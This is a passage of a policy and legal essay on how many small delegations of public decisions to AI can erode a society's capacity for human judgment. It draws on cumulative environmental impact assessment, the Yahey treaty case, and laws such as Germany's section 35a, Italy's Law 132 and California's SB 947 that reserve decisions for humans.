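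Rulings that the Federal Constitutional Court cited in support of this idea may offer a better foundation. In cases about European integration and the euro rescue funds, the court had held that the right to vote protects citizens against commitments that would leave later parliaments with nothing substantial to decide. Any voter can invoke this right, although it protects a power that voters exercise together. A citizen could argue that a parliament without independent expertise keeps its formal powers but can no longer use them. This argument would extend the case law considerably, because the earlier rulings concerned transfers of legal power and budgetary control, neither of which occurs when caseworkers retire.

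### The right to AI

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI", a collective right to help govern the technology. They take the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued that residents should shape their cities together instead of leaving them to experts and markets. They contrast it with rights to an explanation or to contest a decision, which mostly let individuals clarify or correct what a system has already produced. Their right would let communities influence a system's aims, data and acceptable risks through local AI councils and public audits. They warn that participation can become tokenistic if participants cannot change anything.

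*The urban right to AI* (2026) defines a right that includes authority to contest, revise and decommission AI systems that materially shape people's lives. It presents this authority as an addition to individual rights. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that developers repeatedly make choices that combine conflicting preferences, usually without acknowledging it. It proposes analysing those choices with social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

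These proposals are strongest on self-rule, since they involve people before an office adopts a system. But a council with full power over AI could still approve 50 accurate systems one at a time, each for good reasons, and delegate as much in total as a ministry that consulted nobody. The right concerns who governs AI systems, and a community can govern them well even as it stops judging individual cases.

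The power to decommission a system gives the council a reason to preserve human judgment. If switching off the benefits model would stop payments to a million people, the council will not switch it off. To be able to use its power, the council needs a reserve of people who could take over, at least for a time, so a legislature that meant the power to be used would also have to pay for the reserve.

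### Who could claim the right or give it up

On the choice theory of rights, a right-holder must be able to decide whether to enforce the duty owed to her. Humanity cannot make this decision because it has no assembly or spokesman. Adina Preda, who accepts this theory, concludes that a group can have rights only if it has a collective decision procedure.

The interest theory, which Raz holds, avoids the objection in principle because it allows an infant to have rights without being able to enforce them, but in practice someone still has to bring the claim. The most workable reply is to start with the citizens of each country as right-holders instead of humanity, since they have a parliament and can form associations. In the Yahey judgment of 2021, a Canadian First Nation successfully claimed treaty rights against cumulative industrial development. Citizens in general have no such treaty,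 but a statute could specify which associations may sue, as consumer law already does.

A legislature could also give the claim to individuals who would use it. Raz notes that journalists have a right to protect their sources partly because this serves the public's interest. On the same grounds, each reviewer could have a right to regular time to decide cases without AI, and her union could enforce it.

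### Majorities and dissenters

Suppose voters are told about the whole process and choose, by 60% to 40%, to delegate as much as possible. If the collective right rests on self-rule, it seems odd to invoke it against their decision, since democracy can fairly be described as a group's right to make decisions that bind its members.

The reply is that all citizens hold the right jointly, so the majority cannot waive it for the rest. Later generations also have an interest in it. The unborn hold no rights yet, as the German court also said, but today's children will still be voters when the last experienced reviewers have retired. *Neubauer* suggests a reasonable limit, since it gave the legislature wide discretion over how to cut emissions but did not let it leave a drastic burden to later years. A majority could similarly delegate 98% of benefit decisions if it kept enough trained people for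 a later majority to reverse the choice. This reply defends only the means of changing course, so voters who kept those people could go on choosing machines for a century without violating anyone's right.

The other objection is that a collective right to human judgment could override the interests of a claimant who has rent to pay and wants a machine to decide her case today. Critics of group rights fear that the interests of a large group will defeat those of a single person. For a similar reason, Will Kymlicka, who is sympathetic to the claims of minority cultures, is wary of letting groups use their rights to restrict their own members.

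Careful design can avoid most of this conflict. The 90 reviewers would decide only about one claim in 280 without seeing the model's answer. For those claims, the office could pay the claimant at once on the model's answer while a reviewer independently decided a copy of the file. But if the reviewer's answer never counted, she might lose interest, like the university tutors who could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The office could let her answer stand whenever it favoured the claimant, so that her judgment mattered and the claimant lost nothing. A right to have humans decide most claims would be harder to reconcile with claimants' interests, because it would make millions of people wait for decisions they would rather have from a machine.

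## Cumulative impact assessment in environmental law as a model

A country that wants to be able to reverse its delegation to AI has to notice when the next system would leave too few people who can judge. Environmental regulators have faced a similar problem for half a century. A permit to fill an acre of marsh or drill one well may do almost no harm, yet thousands of such permits can ruin a coast or a forest. The regulators' main tool is cumulative impact assessment, a study of a project's effects added to those of other past, present and foreseeable projects.

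### Marshes that nobody decided to destroy

Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied Kahn's account of the Ithaca railway to ecology. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland through the conversion of hundreds of small tracts. Nobody planned the overall loss, and Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes if asked. The Florida Everglades declined in the same way, as people added one more drainage canal or one more well for Miami's drinking water. Worse droughts and hotter fires followed, though no one had chosen them.

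Odum argued that the large decision emerges from the small ones and that the higher levels of government never consider it, though in theory experts at those levels set rules that limit what people decide lower down. He blamed the incentives of politicians, who find it easier to rule on one tract of land than to plan for a region, and of scientists, who earn grants and tenure by solving small problems.

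Odum's remedies were vague. He wanted stronger agencies, more scientists who study whole systems and better teaching, but he expected the problem to last. His diagnosis, that nobody had made a decision about the marshes as a whole, is more useful. If he was right, better decisions about each tract would not have saved them.

### How an assessment works

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, defined a cumulative impact as an action's incremental impact when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever undertakes them. Agencies therefore had to consider other parties' projects as well as their own. The Council noted that cumulative impacts can result from "individually minor but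 collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

The method practitioners developed starts with choosing something to protect, such as a caribou herd. The assessor then sets boundaries in space and time that suit the herd, so she studies its whole range instead of one company's lease and looks far enough ahead to include proposed projects. She chooses a baseline condition from which to measure change. She then adds up the effects of all the projects and compares the total with a threshold beyond which the herd is in danger. The regulator can then set conditions, such as restoring old roads to habitat, or refuse the permit.

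Canada's recovery strategy for boreal caribou sets a threshold of at least 65% undisturbed habitat in a herd's range, which gives the herd a 60% chance of sustaining itself. In a hypothetical range of 10,000 square kilometres, 3,300 are already disturbed, and a series of proposed gas projects would each disturb another 40. Each project would affect 0.4% of the range, so an assessor who looked at them separately could call every one negligible. An assessor who kept a running total would stop the sixth, because it would take the disturbed share past 35%.

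The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the National Environmental Policy Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. An agency that honestly described the combined damage from a new project and earlier ones could therefore still approve the new project.

### A treaty right worn away by permits

In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the Supreme Court of British Columbia did enforce a limit on cumulative impacts. The case concerned the Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in the north-east of the province whose ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty protects their rights to hunt, fish and trap, and government negotiators promised the signatories that they would be as free to hunt and fish as if they had never signed. But the treaty also let the government "take up" land from time to time for settlement, mining, lumbering and other purposes, and it did not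 specify how much.

Over the following decades the province authorised wells, pipelines, roads, logging and other development in Blueberry's territory, and the pace increased sharply after the 1990s. Blueberry sued in March 2015 (Bennett Jones, *BC Supreme Court to Consider Cumulative Impacts of Resource Development*, 2015), and the trial ran from May 2019 to November 2020. Blueberry's complaint was about the combined effect of all the permits rather than any one of them. No Canadian court had previously found that cumulative effects infringed a treaty right, according to *B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty* (Terry, Fortier and colleagues, 2021).

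The evidence included an atlas that Blueberry had commissioned in 2016, based mostly on the province's data. Industry and farming occupied 13% of the 38,000 square kilometres in dispute, but 73% of the area lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance and 84% within 500 metres. In 2018 datasets that the province and several First Nations had built together, 85% of the area was within 250 metres and 91% within 500 metres. The increase may reflect new development, but the later data also included more kinds of disturbance, such as trails and settlements.

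The area within 250 metres of an industrial site can be much larger than the site itself, which explains the gap between 13% and 73%. The atlas lists nearly 20,000 wells, many of them possibly never drilled, and 10,482 hectares of well sites, or about half a hectare per well. A well in untouched forest puts almost 20 hectares within 250 metres of industry, nearly 40 times the area it occupies, while a well beside an existing road adds much less.

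The province objected that the data included projects nobody had built, that not every disturbance harms wildlife, and that people can still hunt in a clear-cut. Justice Emily Burke accepted the data, partly because the province relied on much of it to manage the land. She also heard from community members about how hunting and trapping there had changed.

The province argued that it infringed the treaty only if it took up so much land that no meaningful right to hunt, fish or trap remained. It relied on a 2005 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada that used those words. Burke replied that if courts had to wait until a community had lost its way of life, they could do little to restore it. But she accepted that not every interference infringes the treaty, because the treaty allows the government to take up land. She asked instead whether development had significantly or meaningfully diminished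 Blueberry's rights as part of their way of life, and found that it had.

This test lets a court act on a partial loss without identifying which permit made the loss excessive. A court applying it to delegation could likewise find that a country had lost too much of its capacity to judge, without deciding which office's delegation crossed the limit.

Burke also examined how officials made decisions. In 2011 British Columbia's Forest Practices Board had warned that anyone who measured cumulative effects would have "no one to tell". One official authorised a block of logging and another a well site, but nobody decided on the combined effects. In 2016 the province adopted a framework for assessing cumulative effects on forest biodiversity, aquatic ecosystems, grizzly bears and moose. Officials had planned to finish the first assessments in 2015, but by the summer of 2020 they had completed only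 the one for grizzly bears. The framework set no thresholds and did not change what officials had to do before granting a permit. Burke also found that the province had encouraged "aggressive development" of the area through its royalty programmes, in a passage quoted by The Narwhal.

The Supreme Court of British Columbia declared that the province had breached the treaty and could no longer authorise activities that breached it. The court suspended the ban for six months to allow negotiations, and told both sides to establish enforceable ways of assessing and managing the cumulative impact. It chose declarations over a permanent injunction because declarations let a government work out how to comply.

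### What followed the judgment

The province did not appeal. Fasken's *BC's Agreements with Blueberry River and Other First Nations Reopen Land* (2023) describes an initial deal in October 2021. The province committed C$65 million to land restoration and related work, and 195 forestry and oil and gas projects that already had permits went ahead. A fuller agreement in January 2023 created a C$200 million restoration fund and capped new disturbance, with a limit of 750 hectares a year for oil and gas. Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the agreement aims to cut the industry's new disturbance to about half its level before the judgment. In the most valuable areas, companies pay C$60,000 into the fund for each hectare they newly disturb. The Government of British Columbia's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023) added the disturbance cap to the province's oil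 and gas law.

The agreement did not end the disputes. In May 2024 the province announced a plan to open the Gundy area to oil and gas, according to Carleton University (2024), and Blueberry sued again. Osler, a law firm, reports that Blueberry alleged its chief had agreed to the plan in private meetings without the elected council's knowledge. In March 2025 Blueberry River First Nations announced that the council had exempted six permits in the Gundy area, all belonging to the energy company PETRONAS, from the cap. A community that holds a collective right can therefore waive part of it, but only if it is clear who speaks for the community. Citizens with a collective right to human judgment would need a similar rule about which body could consent to another AI system.

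*Regulation and Litigation of Cumulative Effects Post-Yahey* notes that other First Nations have brought almost identical claims, but leaves open whether they can prove similar facts. In Alberta, two of them challenged the province's whole consultation system, which they say considers only site-specific issues. Alberta replied that they should challenge its decisions one project at a time. JFK Law's *Alberta Court of Appeal Confirms that Systemic Challenge to Provincial Consultation Regime* reports that the court let the systemic challenge proceed to trial in 2025.

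*Yahey* is the closest precedent for the idea that many steps that each look lawful can together breach a collective right. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) call this piecemeal infringement in *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8*. But *Yahey* rested on a treaty promise that the Canadian constitution protects. No government has promised its citizens that a certain number of people will remain able to assess benefit claims, so a legislature would have to make that promise before a court could enforce it.

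### Why assessments often fail

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists tends to treat the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so it underestimates the decline. An office's managers could make the same mistake about their staff's skills. Suppose 1,000 people in the office can decide claims unaided, and that number falls by 30% under each of three successive managers. Only 343 people can then decide claims unaided, but no manager has seen a loss of more than 30%.

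Canada had required cumulative assessment in its federal reviews since the 1990s, but its record is discouraging. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig argued that the usual practice might do more harm than good. Developers produced the assessments for their own applications, so they concentrated on getting one project approved. Assessors often treated cumulative effects as separate from the project's own effects, knew little about ecological thresholds and handled future projects badly. Duinker and Greig wanted governments to study whole regions instead. Their criticism suggests that neither a software supplier nor an office that wants to buy its product should be the one to assess cumulative delegation to AI.

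The requirement has weakened in the United States. The first Trump administration repealed the 1978 definition in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality issued a rule removing all its regulations under the Act. It took effect that April, and the Council confirmed it in January 2026. Federal agencies now rely on their own procedures and on the Act, which since 2023 has referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects without using the word "cumulative".

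The Supreme Court narrowed judicial review in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court faulted the board for not fully studying the additional drilling and refining the railway would bring. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. The majority held that courts must defer substantially to agencies, and that the board did not have to evaluate projects separate in time or place from the railway. The dispute was mainly about projects the railway might cause, but an agency can use the same reasoning to leave out projects whose effects merely add to those of the project under review.

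If a benefits office could leave out every system that another office runs, it would never find a cumulative loss. Still, the complaint behind the American retreat has some merit, since the board's environmental report on the railway ran to more than 3,600 pages. An office that had to write anything comparable before updating its software would give up useful tools. An assessment for delegation should therefore need only a few figures that the office already collects. The floor should also be in a statute, because successive administrations so easily repealed and restored a regulation.

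### An assessment for a benefits agency

The agency in the earlier example makes 10 million benefit decisions a year, enough work for 5,000 caseworkers. It needs to protect people's ability to decide claims without the machine and to see where the rules go wrong. The assessment's boundary should include every office that draws on the same training courses, even if another ministry runs it. It should also extend at least 20 years ahead, because the reviewer pool in the earlier model shrank too slowly for any single year to look alarming. For the baseline, the agency can use payroll and case records to reconstruct its position just before it adopted the first system, and keep that date for every later assessment.

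Four indicators would cover most of what matters: the human-judged share (how much of the work people still do), minutes per review (which can help identify reviewers who only click to approve), the override rate (how often reviewers reject the machine's answer), and the size of the reviewer pool (how many people pass a yearly test on ordinary claims without the machine).

The override rate needs particular care because it can fall either when the model improves or when reviewers miss more of its errors. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch four in five of its errors, so they override it in 4% of cases. Five years later the rate has fallen to 1.6%. The model may now be wrong in only 2% of cases, with reviewers still catching four in five errors. Or it may still be wrong in 5% of cases, with reviewers catching fewer than one error in three. An examiner could tell which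 has happened by planting known errors among the files and counting how many the reviewers find.

Now suppose parliament requires the agency to keep at least 500 caseworkers who can decide claims unaided. The agency proposes five systems over ten years, each more accurate than the staff it would replace. For simplicity, the table excludes reviews that claimants request and is calculated as if the agency keeps only the caseworkers it needs for the remaining decisions.

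| Proposed system | Decisions it takes over each year | Human-judged share afterwards | Caseworkers needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of address and identity | 3.0 million | 70% | 3,500 |
| Renewals | 2.5 million | 45% | 2,250 |
| Income checks | 2.0 million | 25% | 1,250 |
| Housing claims | 1.0 million | 15% | 750 |
| Disability claims | 1.0 million | 5% | 250 |

The first four systems pass. The fifth takes over no more decisions than the fourth, but it would leave the agency with only 250 of the 500 caseworkers it must have, so it would be refused unless the agency accepted conditions. The agency could agree to keep 500 caseworkers, have them spend about half their time deciding claims unaided, and leave them a random sample of disability claims so that they stay in practice on those too. The extra 250 salaries would cost €12.5 million a year at the €50,000 used earlier,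 minus the value of the caseworkers' other work.

Someone outside the agency has to be able to refuse further delegation, since the agency saves money by delegating. A national audit office could check the figures, and the law could require a minister who wanted to go below the floor to ask parliament for a vote. Parliament would then make the large decision, at the level of government where Odum thought it belonged.

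### Assessments of one system at a time

The main tools governments use to assess algorithms don't track cumulative delegation. Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. Officials answer a questionnaire on topics including the people affected, the data and whether the effects are reversible. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, with stricter requirements at the higher ones. The assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act likewise covers one deployer's use of one system.

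The Canadian questionnaire asks whether a system replaces human decisions that require judgment or discretion. But it asks this about each system separately, so a department's tenth such system can get the same score as its first. Departments have to publish their results, so an outsider could start to add them up. To make the assessment cumulative, the government could add a question about how many people would still be able to do the work once this system and all earlier ones were running, and give someone the power to act on the answer. It should keep the existing questions, because an agency could meet every target for its reviewer pool and still use a model that discriminates against disabled claimants.

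### Where the comparison with nature is weak

A forest's condition before industry arrived can serve as a baseline, even if people had long hunted and set fires there, but casework has no natural level of human judgment. Caseworkers in 1990 already relied on rule books and computers, and many of the benefits they administered had not existed a century earlier. Any baseline year an agency chose would be partly arbitrary.

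*Yahey* suggests a way round this. Burke asked whether people could still meaningfully do what Treaty 8 protected. The treaty did not promise that land use would stay as it was in 1899, and she did not require the province to restore that landscape. A legislature could similarly specify what citizens must always be able to get done, such as having a failed benefits model replaced within a certain time, and let the amount of everyday human judging vary.

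A threshold for delegation is also harder to set. Biologists based the caribou figure on data from many herds, whereas nobody has studied enough benefits offices to say at what level of delegation staff stop noticing faults in their office's rules. Even the caribou figure includes a value judgment, since someone had to decide that a 60% chance of survival was enough.

A required recovery time would at least give a reason for choosing one floor over another. If an experienced caseworker can train two newcomers a year, 500 of them could rebuild a workforce of 5,000 in about four and a half years. The 90 reviewers who could handle every appeal in the earlier example would need about 27 years. These estimates ignore people who leave and assume that newcomers don't train others, though rebuilding would be faster if they did. Parliament would still have to decide how long the country could wait,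 but voters can understand and debate that question.

We also know little about how reversible the loss is. An agency can switch off a model in a day, whereas a forest takes decades to grow back, but switching off the model only helps if people can take over. The last people able to do so may know things about the rules that nobody has written down. This uncertainty is a reason to set the first floor somewhat high and lower it if tests show that skills return quickly, since a floor set too low would be harder to correct. A high floor can also do harm, however, if caseworkers make more errors than the model.

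Finally, offices, unlike moose, change their behaviour to satisfy a survey. Even honest measurements depend on choices of method. In *Yahey*, Blueberry's expert divided the disputed area into squares five kilometres wide and found oil and gas features in 90.8% of them. The province's expert used smaller squares and found such features in 56.4%. She agreed in cross-examination that both figures were correct.

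An agency with a target to meet has more ways to manipulate the figures. It could raise its human-judged share from 5% to 10% by giving staff 500,000 changes of address to approve, but staff would learn nothing about disability claims from them. Reviewers could leave files open on their screens to lengthen the average recorded review. The yearly test is harder to manipulate if an outside examiner writes it and reports the results for each type of claim. Testing all 500 caseworkers for a day each would take 500 working days, a little over two people's annual work. An agency could still coach its staff for the test, so the examiner should draw the questions from that year's ordinary files.

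## Laws that reserve decisions for humans

A law that requires an agency to keep a minimum number of trained caseworkers still lets the agency choose which decisions those caseworkers make. A legislature can instead reserve a class of decisions for humans. Unlike an appeal or an opt-out, this sets a minimum of human decision-making that applies even if no one objects.

Suppose parliament reserves the benefits agency's 1 million disability claims for human decision. Humans then make at least 10% of the agency's 10 million decisions, even if no claimant asks for a review. At 2,000 claims per caseworker, this requires 500 caseworkers, the same number as the statutory floor in the earlier example. Claimants cannot waive the rule to get a faster answer.

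The rule still needs enforcing. Claimants do not contest approvals, so someone has to inspect the agency's files to check whether a person really made each approval decision.

### Weizenbaum's objection

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not do certain tasks, even if they can. He granted that a computer might reach correct decisions in court, but thought it would do so on grounds that no human should accept. A judge knows what fear and humiliation are because she has lived a human life. According to Ponce Solé's *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum wanted only humans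 to work as customer service staff, therapists, carers for the elderly, soldiers, judges and police officers.

This objection is unusual because better performance does not answer it. For the same reason, it is hard to prove to someone who cares only about results. For example, a prisoner who would get the same sentence and the same reasons from a judge and a machine may not mind that the machine has never felt fear.

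Weizenbaum's other worry is closer to cumulative delegation. He described large programs that teams had extended over many years until nobody understood them, even though institutions had come to depend on them. He also thought computers had let overloaded institutions avoid reforms they might otherwise have had to make. For example, a benefits office might clear its backlog with software and never ask why its rules produce so many claims.

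### The reserve of humanity

Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, has turned a similar idea into a legal doctrine. *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (Ponce Solé, 2024) defines a "reserve of humanity" as a human decision to exclude AI from areas where the rule of law makes its use inappropriate. He compares it to the Spanish rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers. The reserve would cover discretionary decisions, in which the law leaves an official room to judge what best serves the public. Officials could still use AI for support, but not to make the whole decision.

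One of his reasons is that discretion exists so that an official can respond to the case in front of her. Software that applies fixed rules settles the answer in advance, which English lawyers call fettering a discretion. In 2015, Spain's Supreme Court annulled a provision of a decree that did something similar without AI. A statute had given the government discretion over the prices of certain medicines, and the provision replaced that discretion with an automatic calculation based on a single figure.

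Systems that learn from data are less rigid, but Ponce Solé thinks they lack two abilities that a good decision requires. The first is empathy, without which they cannot understand a claimant's illness or poverty from her point of view. The second is abduction, which means reasoning to the best explanation of an unexpected fact. For example, an official who sees that a reliable claimant has suddenly missed three appointments may guess that she is in hospital and phone to check. He adds that people have a right to a hearing before an unfavourable decision, and that a model whose workings nobody can follow cannot give proper legal reasons. *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos* (Ponce Solé, 2025) repeats the argument after the adoption of the AI Act and cites the European Ombudsman's view that good administration means "being humane and human".

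The argument from abduction has held up least well. Current models routinely suggest explanations for a failed program or a set of symptoms, and one could surely suggest that a claimant is in hospital. Ponce Solé tied his case to the technology of 2023, so a reserve based on what machines cannot do should shrink as they improve. His point about empathy is stronger, though an exhausted caseworker may also show little of it. His best reason may come from another scholar, McCann, who warns that officials will be tempted to hide behind a machine's decision instead of answering for it, and better machines make this more tempting.

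Other Spanish lawyers disagree with the doctrine. Ponce Solé quotes Gamero, who sees no objection in principle to automating discretion where the law does not forbid it, because designing a system well can be a way of adapting to circumstances. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, finds that EU, US and Spanish rules do not prohibit AI in discretionary decisions, and treats Germany as the exception. His finding on the United States relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the revocation did not create a prohibition.

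Covilla suggests that legislators who did not forbid the practice may have wanted to allow it under safeguards. Their silence is weak evidence of this, since Ponce Solé argues that general duties, such as the duty to hear people and give reasons, already rule the practice out. Covilla replies that an explanation of the correlations a model used can sometimes serve as reasons, and that a human could step in when someone raises a point the model cannot handle.

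The two are closer in practice than they appear. Covilla would not let a machine make a discretionary decision alone if the decision could harm the affected person's rights or involved a choice of policy. In his example, software may choose which fruit seller a health authority inspects, but a person must decide whether to penalise the seller. The test is a sensible way to protect individual sellers, but because it assesses harm to each person separately, every health authority could delegate its choice of inspections until no inspector knew which shops to worry about.

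### Four provisions and their wording

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and there is, in Ponce Solé's translation, "neither a discretion nor a margin of appreciation". In Covilla's fruit seller example, an official who chooses between closing the shop, fining the owner and publicising the offence exercises discretion. An official who decides whether the fruit counts as rotten may have a margin of appreciation, but German law recognises such margins only in limited cases. A machine might therefore lawfully decide that the fruit was rotten if a legal provision allowed it.

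Italy's Law 132 of 2025 specifies in more detail what a judge must decide. When courts use AI, the law always reserves to the magistrate "every decision" on interpreting and applying the law, on assessing facts and evidence, and on adopting rulings. The Italian term for magistrate includes prosecutors as well as judges. The requirement covers the steps before the ruling, so a judge who let software decide which witness to believe would break the law even if she chose the sentence herself. The law lets the Ministry of Justice regulate the use of AI for organising court services and simplifying judicial work.

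California's law on firing, signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must "direct a human to corroborate the decision", and may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employer must also notify the employee that it relied on the system. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another California law from about the same time, AB 1979, lets AI advise in hospitals and clinics but not replace a licensed professional's judgment.

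In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account of their meeting in Peru. The statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It does not name an official who must decide, or mention the software that might alert a president to incoming missiles.

| Provision | What it reserves | Who must do what | AI assistance |
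|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Decisions with discretion or a margin of appreciation, and any others that no legal provision opens to full automation | An official must take part in the decision | Allowed |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting rulings | The magistrate must decide each of these | Allowed in support |
| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Where the employer relies primarily on software, a human must corroborate the decision | Allowed, unless the reviewer cannot corroborate the output |
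| US–Chinese statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments affirm human control, without saying who exercises it | Not mentioned |

### A human who only signs

Each of the four provisions allows AI assistance or does not exclude it, so its effect depends on what the human contributes. In the benefits example, a caseworker who decides 2,000 claims a year spends about 50 minutes on each. If approving the model's draft took one minute per claim, ten people could sign all 1 million disability claims. The agency would report that humans had decided every claim, even though ten signatories had replaced 500 caseworkers.

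The German provision does little to prevent a judge from adopting the software's view of the evidence without forming her own, because it restricts only decisions that a machine makes entirely. The Italian provision forbids this, but someone would have to prove that it had happened. Automation bias makes that harder to prove, since the judge may sincerely believe that she decided for herself.

California's legislators tried to specify what the human reviewer must do. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the flag to discipline her. But the law lets a reviewer corroborate the output using either the data that produced it or other information. A reviewer who looks only at the timecards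 the software used will find the same absences and may confirm the mistake.

An earlier version of the bill would have been harder to satisfy with a cursory review. According to a California Legislature analysis, a human reviewer would have had to conduct "an independent investigation" whenever software assisted a decision. In *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney's office likewise promised "independent verification". When the Senate passed the final bill, his office promised only "verification".

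Employers can also dispute whether the duty applies to them. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law does not define "primarily relies". The law partly compensates by requiring the employer to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules. However, that clause refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", wording apparently left over from an earlier draft, so an employer might argue that it does not cover dismissals. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and workers have no clear right to bring their own lawsuits.

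If the law required reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, inspectors could check the order of the entries, which is much easier than judging how independently a reviewer thought.

### Which decisions to choose

The provisions use different tests for which decisions to reserve for humans. Germany's depends on discretion, Italy's on the office of the person deciding, California's on the harm to the employee, and the nuclear statement's on irreversible catastrophe. Ponce Solé recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. One case cannot show that people generally judge warnings better than machines, but where a mistake could start a nuclear war, even a small chance that a human would catch it matters a great deal.

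None of these tests identifies the decisions that people need to keep making for a society to remain able to judge. A German office may automate cases that involve no discretion, such as checks against an income threshold, if the law permits it. Beginners can practise on these ordinary cases before they handle harder ones. An office that kept only its hardest decisions for humans could, after 20 years, have nobody who had learned to make them.

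California's law covers decisions that are serious but fairly rare. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), a bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, as well as independent contractors. Hiring involves far more decisions than firing, because an employer may reject hundreds of applicants for each person it takes on, but the enacted law still lets employers leave shortlisting to software.

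A legislature can also shrink a reserve without amending it. If the reserve covers decisions that require discretion, parliament can replace "reasonable excuse" with a list of six excuses, and the decision then falls outside the reserve. Ponce Solé's slides mention a Danish political agreement that encourages lawmakers to write "digitally ready" legislation, with rules that software can apply. Clear rules help claimants see what they are entitled to, but they also move judgment from thousands of officials to a few drafters.

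### The price in worse decisions

At the error rates used earlier, caseworkers wrongly refuse 8% of valid claims and the model 5%. Reserving all 1 million disability claims for humans could therefore cause as many as 30,000 extra wrongful refusals a year, if every claim were valid. Weizenbaum would presumably have accepted extra errors of this kind in a court or a therapist's office, but a disabled claimant seems to have little reason to accept them for the sake of a caseworker's training.

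Much of the loss of accuracy disappears if the model checks the human. Suppose a caseworker decides each claim before the model gives its own answer. If she refuses a claim that the model would approve, a second caseworker decides it without seeing either answer. If all three make errors independently, only about 1% of valid claims end in refusal, far fewer than with the model alone. If the first caseworker makes every error that the model makes, about 5.2% do, which is close to the model's own rate. The rate could approach 8% if the second caseworker also shared the first one's mistakes. These figures ignore claims that the agency should have refused, but they show that reserving decisions for humans need not reduce accuracy if the law fixes the order of work.

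The agency would still pay for the caseworkers, and claimants might wait longer. In medicine, the delay could harm patients. Reserving decisions for humans makes least sense where speed matters, the machine is clearly better and a human check adds little, as with software that warns a nurse of a failing heart.

### One exception at a time

Rules that reserve decisions for people usually have exceptions. Spain's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights reserves discretionary decisions for people unless legislation provides for automating them with suitable guarantees. A 2022 Estonian bill proposed letting machines exercise discretion where an agency's internal guidelines specified precisely enough how to use it. The Social Code, not Section 35a, governs German benefit claims. It allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the particular case, and it does not exclude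 discretionary decisions.

California's law already has exceptions for some aviation and defence work, and for workers whose union agreement explicitly waives it and protects them in other ways. Legislators also narrowed the bill as it progressed. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they removed workers' right to sue, replaced a right to a copy of 12 months of data with a right to a description, and authorised the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law instead of requiring the Commissioner to do so. Under the 4 June version, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), employers had to have a human check the output only if they relied primarily on it.

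Each of these changes may have been reasonable, and some probably helped the bill avoid a second veto. But exceptions can accumulate just as delegations can. A parliament that exempts simple renewals one year and housing claims the next might never vote on how much human judgment should remain. Ponce Solé would let only parliament authorise the automation of discretion, under the slogan "No Automation Without Representation". However, he thinks a general statute would be enough, without a separate one for each use. Parliament could then vote once and let agencies make all the later choices.

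The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli describes a similar process in *The Privatized State* (2020), in which governments outsource public functions, such as running welfare offices and prisons, to private organisations. Legislators cannot settle every case in advance, so whoever applies a law also partly makes it, for instance by deciding which excuses for a missed appointment count. On Cordelli's broadly Kantian view, such decisions can rightfully bind citizens only if they come from public institutions acting in everyone's name. Even an honest and efficient contractor's decisions are still private judgments. As outsourcing spreads, citizens are increasingly subject to such judgments, and Cordelli concludes that a thoroughly privatised state cannot rule legitimately.

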